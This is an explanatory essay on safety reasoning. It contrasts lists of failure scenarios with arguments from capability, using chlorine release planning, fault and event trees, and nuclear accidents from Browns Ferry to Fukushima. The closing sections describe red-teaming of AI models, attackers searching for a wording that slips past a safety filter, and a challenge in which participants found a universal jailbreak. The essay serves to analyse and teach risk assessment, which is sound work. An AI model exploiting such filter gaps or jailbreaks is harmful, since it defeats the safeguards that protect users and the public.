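# Listing failure scenarios versus arguing from capability in safety reasoning

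## Two ways to argue about danger and safety

Scenario enumeration and the argument from capability are two ways of judging whether a system could cause serious harm. In scenario enumeration, the analyst lists failure scenarios, which are sequences of events that each end in a specified harm. The analyst then assesses them one at a time and bases the verdict on the list. In an argument from capability, the analyst concludes from what the system can do that some route to harm exists, without specifying the route. Chemical engineers use both. In the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, one side often asks for a scenario and the other replies that the capability is enough.

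A small chlorine store shows the difference. In the United States, a site that keeps more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine in one vessel or process must file a Risk Management Plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). *Ask Dr. ALOHA* (2008), a tutorial by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration on its gas-cloud software, works through the plan for an invented waterworks with two one-ton tanks in an open-walled shed. The plant's consultant first assumes that all 4,000 pounds escape within ten minutes, on a clear night with little wind. The software calculates that the danger zone extends 3.3 miles, to where the gas has thinned to three parts per million. The calculation does not consider how the chlorine escaped. EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2000), guidance for chemical warehouses, states that the operator need not find a possible cause of the vessel's failure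 and may not consider how often such a failure is likely to occur.

For the second half of the plan, the consultant has to name a specific way the chlorine could escape. In the companion tutorial, also part of NOAA's *Ask Dr. ALOHA*, she asks the plant's manager and the managers of other waterworks what tends to go wrong, and chooses a leak from a three-quarter-inch fill valve while someone is refilling a tank. This time only 453 pounds escape, over 19 minutes, because the evaporating chlorine chills the tank until the release stops. The danger zone shrinks to 1.1 miles, partly because less chlorine escapes and partly because the second calculation assumes more ordinary weather.

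The valve scenario shows the chilling effect, which the worst case ignores. The worst case covers the valve, the hose, a collision and sabotage all at once, as long as no more than 4,000 pounds can get out. But somebody who argues from capability still has to say where the system ends, and the limit depends on that choice. EPA defines the worst case by the largest single vessel or pipe and does not add up vessels that a closed valve separates, whereas NOAA's consultant counts both of her tanks because they feed one line. According to the warehouse guidance, a forklift could puncture several drums and spill more than the official worst case. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* defines the worst case more strictly, as the worst consequence that is physically possible, however unlikely.

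### Some scenario, every scenario

Showing that a system is safe takes much more proof than showing that it is dangerous. A system is dangerous if at least one possible course of events leads to the harm, and safe if none does. One possible scenario that leads to the harm is therefore enough to establish danger. If engineers rule out a thousand scenarios, they establish safety only if no other possible scenario leads to the harm.

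Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, makes the same point about computers: an observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had said something similar about software tests, which can reveal bugs but never prove there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception. If a function accepts only finitely many inputs, a programmer can prove it has no bugs by trying them all. A function of two true-or-false inputs, for example, has four cases. A chlorine shed has no such complete list of cases, and the federal rule on release scenarios, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Risk Management Program* (2022), introduces its list with the words "should include, but are not limited to".

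People can keep repairing the list of failure scenarios. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security claims to scientific theories as the philosopher Karl Popper described them, and to mathematical theorems as Imre Lakatos did. When someone finds a counterexample, the next version of the claim has to deal with it, so the claim improves but is never complete.

The asymmetry also causes trouble for people who warn of danger. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, Herley says, "If I tell you something is insecure, you can't ever prove me wrong." An engineer can check a named scenario, for example by testing a valve. But a failed search can't refute a bare claim that some route to failure exists, so the claim needs support beyond the fact that nobody has refuted it.

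Almost nothing is safe in the strict sense, so in practice "safe" usually means that the total probability of all the harmful scenarios is low enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a threshold for an AI model: the risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people is at least one in ten million per year. Under such a threshold, a single scenario establishes danger only if it is probable enough to cross the threshold by itself. A system can also be over the threshold when no single scenario is. For example, twenty separate scenarios, each with a chance of one in a hundred million per year, add up to two in ten million, twice the threshold.

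### The four arguments

Each style can support either conclusion, which gives four arguments.

| Argument | What it must prove | Who typically uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger from a named scenario | This sequence of events can happen, and it ends in the harm. | Security testers, accident investigators, critics of a particular design |
| Danger from capability | The system is able to do the harm, and something will supply a route. | Regulators who set limits by quantity, people who warn of catastrophic AI risk |
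| Safety from a checked list | Every scenario on the list is impossible, rare enough or under control, and the list omits nothing important. | Plant operators, nuclear and aviation engineers |
| Safety from inability | Every route to the harm requires a capability that the system lacks. | Sites with too little poison to reach the neighbors, AI developers |

An argument from capability can easily skip the step from being able to cause harm to being likely to cause it. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, separate a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the likelihood that the source does actual damage. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in the liner Queen Elizabeth. Two tons of chlorine are also a hazard, but showing that they pose a risk requires a further premise about worn valves,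 careless refills and how many years the shed will stand. A chess master, unlike chlorine, looks for a way to succeed, so a beginner can expect to lose without being able to name the losing move. The strength of an argument from capability therefore depends largely on what is supposed to turn the capability into harm.

European law on chemical sites uses three of the four arguments. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, sorts sites into tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold, regardless of how a release might happen. For the most acutely toxic category, the lower tier starts at 5 tonnes and the upper tier at 20. This is reasoning from capability, though it leads to a duty to take precautions, not a verdict that the site is too dangerous to run. Operators in the upper tier must then argue for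 safety from a checked list, in a safety report which demonstrates that they have identified the possible accident scenarios and taken the necessary measures against them.

The directive also allows safety arguments based on inability. The European Commission can propose to drop a substance from the law if it is "impossible in practice" for that substance to cause a major accident, for reasons such as its physical form or how readily it disperses. But the test covers normal and abnormal conditions "which can reasonably be foreseen", so someone still has to list those conditions. The American rule contains a similar exemption. According to NOAA, an operator can skip the alternative scenarios if a worst-case release would not affect the public and the process has had no accident with specified offsite consequences in the past five years. The invented waterworks does not qualify, because several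 neighborhoods and a shopping center lie within the worst-case distance of 3.3 miles. If the shed were in a desert, the same distance would support an argument for safety.

### Three purposes

People make these arguments to find out how large a risk is, to decide what to fix, or to persuade someone. These purposes are easy to confuse, and an argument that works for one can be useless for another.

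The leaking fill valve is a good guide to repairs, since the staff could replace the valve or change how they refill the tanks. But it is a poor measure of the total risk because it is only one of many ways chlorine could escape. Emergency planners can use the 3.3-mile figure to see how far away people might need help. The figure doesn't measure likelihood, and the repairs it suggests are blunt, such as keeping less chlorine or building an enclosure around the tanks. NOAA notes that the consultant may model more leaks than the rule requires if doing so would help her and the manager understand the hazards or talk to emergency responders and the public. The best leak for explaining the hazard at a town meeting may not be the one that contributes most to the risk.

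Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the full set of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Each scenario is listed with its likelihood and consequence as a triplet. They object to the common shortcut of multiplying likelihood by consequence because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same thing.

Kaplan and Garrick also report an objection to the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents from 1975. Critics had argued that no analysis of this kind deserves trust, however careful, because any list of scenarios is finite and reality is infinite. Kaplan and Garrick grant that this is a valid point about risk analysis, but deny that it settles whether to build reactors, because whatever society does instead has its own unlisted scenarios. The objection matters when the purpose is to estimate the size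 of the risk, and matters much less when the purpose is to choose what to do. Even a perfect estimate would not settle the choice, since a decision also depends on costs and benefits. A small risk that a cheap valve removes may deserve attention before a large one that nobody can afford to reduce.

A safety document can be persuasive and still fail the other two purposes completely. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes "paper safety", in which a safety document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. Such a document may satisfy its reader without identifying any risks.

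### The probability rules

Four rules of probability cover nearly all the arithmetic in these arguments. The figures below are invented for the chlorine shed.

*Conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose the fill valve leaks in 1 refill out of 100, and when it leaks, the operator fails to close it in time in 1 case out of 10. The probability that the operator fails to close the valve in time, given a leak, is 0.1.

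The probability of A *and* B is the probability of A multiplied by the conditional probability of B given A, so it can never be higher than the probability of A alone. If a refill has a 0.01 probability of leaking and the operator has a 0.1 probability of failing to stop a leak, the probability of an unstopped leak is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 refill in 1,000.

Two events are *independent* if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. Only then can an analyst find the probability of both by multiplying their individual probabilities. If two safety valves each stick 1 time in 100, independently, both stick 1 time in 10,000. But if frost tends to jam both, so that the second sticks half the time when the first does, the probability that both stick is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200, which is fifty times as high.

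The probability of "A or B", meaning that at least one of the two events happens, is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen. It is never less than the probability of A alone. If a hose fails in a given year with probability 0.02 and a valve with probability 0.01, independently, the chance of at least one failure is 0.02 + 0.01 − 0.0002 = 0.0298. When the events can't both happen, there is nothing to subtract. Kaplan and Garrick therefore recommend scenario categories that do not overlap, so that an analyst can add their likelihoods.

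### The safety case

In many industries, the finished argument for safety is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins and colleagues date its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The developer bears the burden of proof. As Buhl and colleagues put it, the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise.

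A safety case has three basic parts: a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. The evidence includes test results, inspection records and calculations. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* defines it as the link between the two. The argument is also the part most easily left out. For example, a waterworks might claim that its chlorine will never harm the neighbors, and offer ten years of clean valve inspections as evidence. The inspections provide little information about the risk of a truck hitting the chlorine shed. To connect them to the claim, the operator needs either a list of the ways the chlorine could cause harm, with valve failure as the only serious one, or a reason why the other ways cannot matter. Feakins and colleagues find a similar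 gap in one published AI safety case, which supports its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly with evidence and gives no argument.

A safety case can contain a checked list of failure scenarios, an argument from inability, or some of each. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes inability arguments as part of a shift from traditional reasoning about failures toward arguments about how a model behaves and what it can do. Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case based on inability. Its top claim is that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it stays below certain capability "red lines". The evidence includes test results and the findings of outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave. But someone has to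 choose the red lines and justify the claim that a model below them is safe. For that, the sketch relies on expert consultation and on a risk identification report that lists risks in a taxonomy.

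## How lists of failures are built

Engineers usually derive their lists of failures from the design of the system, so they can write one for a plant that doesn't exist yet. Security specialists and AI researchers more often collect theirs from experience, such as past attacks and test results.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the harm and works back to its causes. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, traces the method to Bell Labs, where engineers developed it in 1962 for the American ballistic missile program.

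The analyst first chooses the top event, the unwanted event at the top of the fault tree. If it is too general, the analysis becomes unmanageable, and if it is too specific, the tree misses too much. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a training text from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), advises analysts to state both what goes wrong and when, as in "Motor fails to start when power is applied."

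The analyst then writes down the immediate causes of the top event and joins them with an OR gate if any one of them is enough to produce it, or an AND gate if all of them have to occur. The analyst breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at the basic events. A sensible place to stop is the level of valves, relays and other parts for which failure records exist.

The entries under an OR gate are more specific descriptions of the event above it. "The valve is closed because of human error" is one way for "the valve is closed" to be true. The entries under an AND gate are causes that together produce the event above it. For example, a plant loses its on-site power when two generators and a battery all fail.

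The steps from a failure back to its causes have to be small. Vesely and colleagues teach this with a tank that a pump fills in 60 seconds. A pressure switch should then open a relay, which cuts the power to the pump, and a timer should do the same if the switch sticks. If the pump keeps running, the tank bursts. Students often jump from the burst tank straight to the pressure switch and miss the relay. If the relay's contacts weld shut, the pump keeps running regardless of what the switch and the timer do. With their handbook's failure data, the relay accounts for 86 percent of the probability of a burst.

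### A worked example

Suppose two pumps feed cooling water to a reactor through one valve, and either pump can supply enough. The top event is that no water reaches the reactor. It occurs if the valve fails closed (A), or if the first pump (B) and the second pump (C) both fail. The layout comes from the handbook, and the probabilities below are invented.

A cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. The valve and the first pump together form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the valve's failure is enough without the pump's. This tree has two minimal cut sets:

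- A
- B and C

In a larger tree the same part can appear in several places, and the analyst then needs algebra to find the minimal cut sets. For example, "(A or B or C) and (A or (B and C))" looks more complicated than the tree above, but it reduces to "A or (B and C)". Two trees with the same minimal cut sets describe the same failures. The analysis is meant to produce a list of these sets, each of which is a failure scenario reduced to its causes.

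Suppose the valve fails with probability 0.001 and each pump fails with probability 0.02. If the pumps fail independently, both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The top event then has probability 0.001 + 0.0004, minus a negligible overlap, or about 0.0014. The valve contributes about 70 percent of this.

But the two pumps may have the same manufacturer, stand in the same room and depend on the same mechanic. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Vesely and colleagues give the example of an operator who miscalibrates every sensor in a system. Suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that disables both pumps at once. Each pump still fails with probability 0.02, of which 0.002 comes from the shared cause and about 0.018 from causes that affect only that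 pump.

| Route to the top event | Pumps independent | A tenth of pump failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Valve fails | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Pumps fail separately | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| Shared cause disables both pumps | none | 0.0020 |
| Total | 0.0014 | 0.0033 |

The total has more than doubled, although neither pump has become less reliable. The shared cause now contributes about 60 percent of the total, so it is the first thing to fix. Halving its contribution would reduce the total to 0.0023. Adding a third pump of the same kind would reduce it only to 0.0030 if the shared cause disabled that pump as well.

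Engineers call the shared fraction beta. They often estimate it from a scored checklist covering the equipment's design, installation and maintenance, so the figure that most affects the result can be largely a matter of judgment.

Wellock describes a dispute, beginning in 1969, in which estimates differed far more than this. The dispute was over how often a reactor would need an emergency shutdown and fail to shut down. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. E. P. Epler, the consultant who had raised the problem, allowed for common causes of failure, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect in every relay. A defect of that kind had already disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany.

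### Event trees

An event tree runs the other way, from a first fault to what happens next. It splits in two at each safeguard, which either works or fails. Suppose a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water. The fuel stays intact if the emergency cooling works and melts if it fails. If the fuel melts, the next split is whether the containment building holds.

Each path through the tree is a failure scenario or a safe ending. To find how likely a path is, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the first fault by the conditional probability of each later branch. The analyst then adds up the results for the paths that end in the harm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives an example total of 3.8 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or one damaged core every 26,316 reactor-years.

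The probabilities at the splits usually come from fault trees. If the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling consists of the valve and pumps from the worked example, the path to melted fuel has a frequency of 0.001 × 0.0033, or 3.3 in a million per year. This assumes that the break does not also damage the pumps. If it might, the analyst needs a new fault tree for the pumps that assumes the pipe has broken.

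### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, made this combination of trees famous. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had commissioned it to replace an embarrassing 1957 study. The earlier study estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people, and it called such an accident very unlikely based only on a poll of experts. According to Wellock, attempts in the 1960s to produce better estimates of the probability gave wildly inconsistent results. One contractor, working from limited operating data, put the upper limit for major accidents at one every 500 reactor-years. Another estimate was as low as one in ten million billion.

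Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), directed the new study, which took a staff of about 60 three years and cost about four million dollars. American commercial reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years and had never melted their fuel, so the team could not estimate the risk by counting accidents. It could, however, use records of how often pumps, valves and operators failed to calculate how often whole systems would fail.

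The Reactor Safety Study began with fault trees alone, which worked well for the failure of a single system but poorly for accidents in which several safety systems affect one another. The team therefore used event trees to define thousands of possible accident sequences and fault trees to estimate how often each system in them would fail. They analyzed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980.

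The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors. It estimated that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant in the short term. It put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million per year for all 100 reactors, about the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many. Critics attacked such comparisons and the calculations behind them, and the NRC partly rejected the study in 1979.

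The list itself held up better than the comparisons. Its estimate of the chance of a meltdown was fifty times the one-in-a-million figure that regulators had long assumed. Wellock reports that the main contributors were small pipe breaks, human error and common causes, rather than the spectacular ruptures that had dominated earlier thinking. The NRC used these findings after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

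Rasmussen's team conceded that there was "no way of proving that all possible accident sequences" were on the list. They thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one, partly because they had located every significant store of radioactive material in the plant, and a large release was possible only if the reactor fuel melted. Even an accident that nobody had imagined would have to melt the fuel, and the team knew the physical conditions under which that could happen. This reasoning resembles an inability argument, since it depends on what any large release requires rather than on having listed every way one could happen.

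### Other ways to derive a list

In failure mode analysis, the analyst starts with a single component and lists each way it can fail and what each failure would do to the system. Vesely and colleagues apply the method to two amplifiers connected in parallel, each of which fails with probability 0.001. In 90 percent of failures the circuit opens, and the other amplifier keeps working. In 5 percent there is a short circuit, which makes the whole system fail. The remaining 5 percent covers 28 other failure modes, and they cautiously assume that any of these would also make the system fail. The probability of system failure is then about 2 in 10,000, which is 200 times what it would be if the system failed only when both amplifiers failed independently (one in a million).

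A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from what a section of a plant is supposed to do. A team goes through the drawings and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. At the waterworks from the previous section, "reverse flow" in the chlorine line would lead the team to ask whether water could run back toward the tank, which matters because wet chlorine corrodes steel. The guide words help the team come up with questions that nobody had thought to ask.

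Attack trees look like fault trees but start from an attacker's goal. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, who popularized them in 1999, used the example of opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination, and any of these is enough. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief must both listen in and get the owner to say it aloud, so the tree joins these two steps with an AND gate. Analysts often label the branches with a cost or a required skill instead of a probability, because a thief deliberately looks for the easiest route. Rasmussen's team could not fully cover sabotage because they found no convincing way to estimate how likely anyone was to try it.

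| Method | Starts from | Question for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | An unwanted event | What could cause this? |
| Event tree | A first fault | What follows if each safeguard works or fails? |
| Failure mode analysis | One component | How can this part fail, and what would that do? |
| HAZOP | The intended operation of a section of a plant | What if the flow, pressure or another quantity is wrong? |
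| Attack tree | An attacker's goal | How could someone achieve this? |

### Threat catalogs and red-team lists

A threat catalog is compiled independently of any particular design. The best-known one in computer security is ATT&CK, maintained by MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization. MITRE (2026) describes it as "grounded in real-world observations". Its main sources are published reports of break-ins, which analysts sort by tactic (what the attacker was trying to achieve at that stage) and technique (how the attacker tried to achieve it).

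In October 2025, the part of the catalog on company and government networks had 14 tactics, 216 techniques and 475 more specific sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The whole catalog also described 176 groups of attackers and 910 pieces of software. The maintainers update it about twice a year. In April 2026, they split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The October release, also described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), added attacks on American water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. A sister catalog called ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, including some that researchers have only demonstrated.

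The AI Risk Repository at MIT takes its entries from documents rather than incidents. Its compilers searched for existing classifications of AI risks, copied out each risk and sorted it by cause and subject. They began in 2024 with 777 risks from 43 documents, and by 2025 the total had passed 1,600. Each entry is a risk that somebody thought worth listing, whether or not it has ever happened. Many entries overlap because different authors describe the same danger in different words, so nobody can add up their probabilities as if the entries were minimal cut sets.

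Developers build a red-team list for an AI model by asking people to make the model misbehave. Some testers are specialists, for example in biology or computer security, and others are paid members of the public. They try requests, rephrase the ones the model refuses, and record the conversation and how harmful the result was. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic published nearly 39,000 such attempts against its own models. Developers also use one model to write large numbers of attacks on another, and a third to pick out the harmful answers. They collect the failures in a list that they can use for further training and for testing later versions.

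Lists gathered from experience have an advantage over derived ones because they record attacks that have already worked against somebody, including some that an analyst building a fault tree might have left out as far-fetched. But an attack that worked on one system may not work on another, so a bank that uses ATT&CK still has to check which of the techniques its own defenses would stop.

### What lists do well

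Lists help engineers find specific repairs. In the pressure tank example, the obvious repair is to replace the single relay with a pair. Working through the tree also led Vesely and colleagues to a more serious mistake in the design, which monitored the controls instead of the pressure. They recommended a relief valve on the tank and no timer. Lambert (1975), in *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*, describes a computer program that ranks basic events and cut sets by importance, to show where a system is weak and which upgrade would help most. The program can work with relative failure rates, so an engineer who knows only that relays fail six times as often as tanks can still find out which to improve first.

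A reviewer can also check a list one entry at a time. Many safety rules require that no single failure can disable a system, so the fault tree must have no minimal cut set with only one event in it. A computer can search for such sets, and also for shared causes if the analysts have labeled every component with its manufacturer, location and the person who maintains it. A cut set whose components all have the same label needs further examination. According to Vesely and colleagues, deciding which of these cut sets matter is the hardest and slowest part of the job.

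Finally, a list makes assumptions explicit. In the worked example, the analyst had to write down that a tenth of pump failures have a shared cause. A critic who thinks the figure is a fifth can redo the calculation and get 0.0053 instead of 0.0033. They then know exactly what they disagree about, and can check the maintenance records to see how often both pumps have failed together.

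## What a list leaves out

The completeness problem is the difficulty of showing that a list of failure scenarios omits nothing important. Nobody can list every accident a reactor could have, but a list doesn't need to include them all. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, counted an omission as significant only if it would at least double the overall risk. By that standard, a list can be complete even if it leaves out thousands of far-fetched scenarios, though omitting a single common accident can make it badly wrong.

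### Where the gaps come from

Analysts leave out some causes on purpose, because they lack the method or money to model them or have good reason to think they hardly matter. Small omissions can still add up. Fault-tree software usually discards minimal cut sets below some probability, since it can't process millions of them. Epstein and Rauzy, in *Can We Trust PSA?*, calculate how much risk this can leave out. Suppose the software keeps 1,000 cut sets with a probability of one in a billion each and drops a million with a probability of one in 100 billion each. The kept sets add up to one in a million and the dropped sets to ten in a million, so the software reports less than a tenth of the risk.

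A list can also miss interactions between parts that look unrelated. Lewis and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, whose baggage door could fail and buckle the structure between the baggage and the passengers. The hydraulic lines ran along that structure, so engineers could have analyzed the door and the hydraulics separately, each correctly, and still missed the accident. A Boeing 747 that hit the runway lights in San Francisco lost two hydraulic systems but landed safely because its designers had placed another system well away from them.

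Human actions are harder to list than mechanical failures. A fault tree can include an operator who forgets to close a valve. But operators under pressure also do things that no procedure mentions, and these can make an accident worse or end it.

A list also leaves out causes that nobody has thought of. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers at Los Alamos were experts who understood the underlying physics and knew how much was at stake, but they neglected the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

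An opponent makes all of these gaps worse. Unlike frost, a burglar looks for what the defender overlooked, such as a window without an alarm. A scenario can therefore become more likely because it is missing from the defender's list.

### The nuclear record

Rasmussen's team published their list of reactor accidents in 1975, so readers can compare it with later events. In 1977 the NRC asked for a review, which the physicist Harold Lewis led. His group endorsed fault trees and event trees as methods but could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. The group was sure that the stated margin of error, a factor of five, was too small. Lewis said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television episode *Nuclear Reactors* that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated the uncertainty in their conclusions".

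The reviewers disagreed about how complete the list of accident sequences was. Nobody had found a new sequence since 1975 that would double or triple the estimated risk. Some reviewers concluded that undiscovered sequences would raise the estimate by a small multiple at most, while others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could show, for a machine this complex, that the combined probability of all sequences, known and unknown, was much lower than experience already implied.

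EPRI, the electric utilities' research institute, was more confident. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the study's results were probably too pessimistic, and at worst were too optimistic by a factor of less than four. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and called the peer review inadequate.

By then, one serious accident could already be compared with the list. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to the sealing around some cables. The fire disabled safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Seven of the reactor's eleven relief valves failed early, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. The only remaining source of water was a pump meant for the control rods, which was too small to supply the reactor for long.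 The staff repaired the valves in time.

Rasmussen's team had considered fires and judged that they added negligible risk. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the study had not predicted the accident. It had listed fire as a cause but had not listed this sequence of events as a significant risk.

The final version of the study, published seven months after the fire, put the chance that such a fire would have led to a core melt at 1 in 300. Lewis and colleagues objected to this calculation. The last four valves had failed because their shared air supply ran out, but the team treated the time of failure as random, which implied a 63 percent chance that they would have failed sooner. By the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of gasoline would have about a one-in-seven chance of going 500 on the next.

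The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania happened in March 1979, six months after the Lewis review. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, the pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They concluded from other instruments that the reactor had too much water, and they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held.

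The list included most elements of the accident. Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances such as a loss of feedwater) among the important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities in research and regulation did not reflect this. But the list did not include operators deliberately turning down a working safety system because their instruments had misled them. Operating records already showed that much the same thing had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, at low power and without damage.

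Lewis and colleagues had suspected that the study gave operators too little credit for stopping accidents. This fit their view that human intervention had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. At Three Mile Island, however, operators made the accident worse.

In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the power grid. The emergency generators started, but a tsunami about 14 meters high arrived less than an hour later. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for one of about 6 meters. The water flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

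Total loss of power at a reactor was a standard scenario, and in 1978 Lewis and colleagues had named tsunamis among the events that could disable several systems at once. In 2008, TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 meters was possible, but the managers asked for more study and did not build a higher wall. The sequence was on the list, but most analyses left out accidents at several reactors at once, because analysts usually studied one reactor at a time.

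| Accident | Already on a list | Missing or set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | Fire, as a negligible risk | A cable fire that disables several safety systems together |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Transients, small leaks and human error | Operators who cut back working emergency cooling because of misleading instruments |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Tsunamis and total loss of power | A wave this high in the plant's defenses, and meltdowns at several reactors |

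Each of the three accidents began with a cause the experts already knew about. They misjudged how likely it was, misjudged what it would disable, or responded to it badly. Three accidents are too few to prove that this is typical, but they suggest that engineers should re-examine the entries they have dismissed as well as search for new ones.

### How the regulator handles gaps

The NRC now has a formal procedure for handling omissions from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the method that grew out of Rasmussen's study. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) defines completeness uncertainty as uncertainty from contributors to risk that are not in the model, and separates omissions the analyst knows about from those nobody has recognized.

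If the plant's analysts know that the model omits something, such as earthquakes or accidents while the reactor is shut down, they can extend the model or use a bounding analysis, which replaces the missing detail with a pessimistic assumption. Suppose a model leaves out tornadoes, and a tornado strong enough to damage the plant strikes once in ten million years. The analysts can assume that every such tornado melts the core. If the rest of the model gives one melt in 100,000 years, tornadoes add at most 1 percent to the melt rate, and the analysts can leave them out.

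Analysts can't bound an omission that nobody has recognized. For such omissions, Drouin and colleagues rely on safety margins and on monitoring the plant and correcting what goes wrong, without offering a probability. They also mention aging and organizational factors, which analysts usually leave out because there is no agreed way to model them. Fukushima shows how much leaving out organizational factors can matter, since TEPCO's slow response to its own calculation was an organizational failure.

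### Estimating what nobody has seen

A record of past failures can be used to estimate how often new types of failure will occur. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to do this while breaking German codes in the Second World War. Suppose a group of waterworks has recorded 200 failures and sorted them by type, and 30 of them are the only example of their type. The Good-Turing estimate is that 30/200, or 15 percent, of the next failures will be of types not yet in the record.

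Of the 200 failures in the record, 30 are the only example of their type. Only those 30 would have been new to someone who had seen the other 199. The next failure should therefore have about a 15% chance of being a new type.

The estimate doesn't measure how serious the new failures will be. It also depends on how finely people sort the record. If a clerk counts leaks from brass valves and steel valves as separate types, more types will have only one example, and the estimate will go up.

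Under the statistical "rule of three", if something has not failed in *n* trials, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate, and this falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 refills without a leak, a waterworks can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 refill in 100 leaks.

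Rasmussen's team had about 200 reactor-years of operation without a core melt. From that record, the rule of three puts the melt rate below 3 in 200 reactor-years, or one every 67. The team's estimate was 300 times lower than this limit, and the difference rested entirely on their list of failure scenarios and the failure rates they used with it.

Both methods assume that future cases will resemble past ones, and this assumption fails if conditions change. Three hundred refills in summer are little evidence of how the valve will work in January, when frost may stiffen it.

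An adversary deliberately breaks the assumption that future inputs will be drawn the same way as the test inputs. Suppose an AI model's filter blocks dangerous requests, but one wording in a million gets past it. Testers who try 3,000 random wordings will almost certainly see no failures. The rule of three then puts the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which is correct for random wordings. But an attacker can search until one wording works and then use it every time. The filter's failure rate against that attacker rises from one in a million to nearly 100 percent, although the filter has not changed. The Good-Turing estimate fails for a similar reason, because attackers can avoid the types of attack that defenders already know.

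### How much does AI red teaming cover?

A test of such filters, which Anthropic reported in 2025, shows the limits of a clean record. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer every forbidden question in the test. Anthropic then put a revised version online for a week. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

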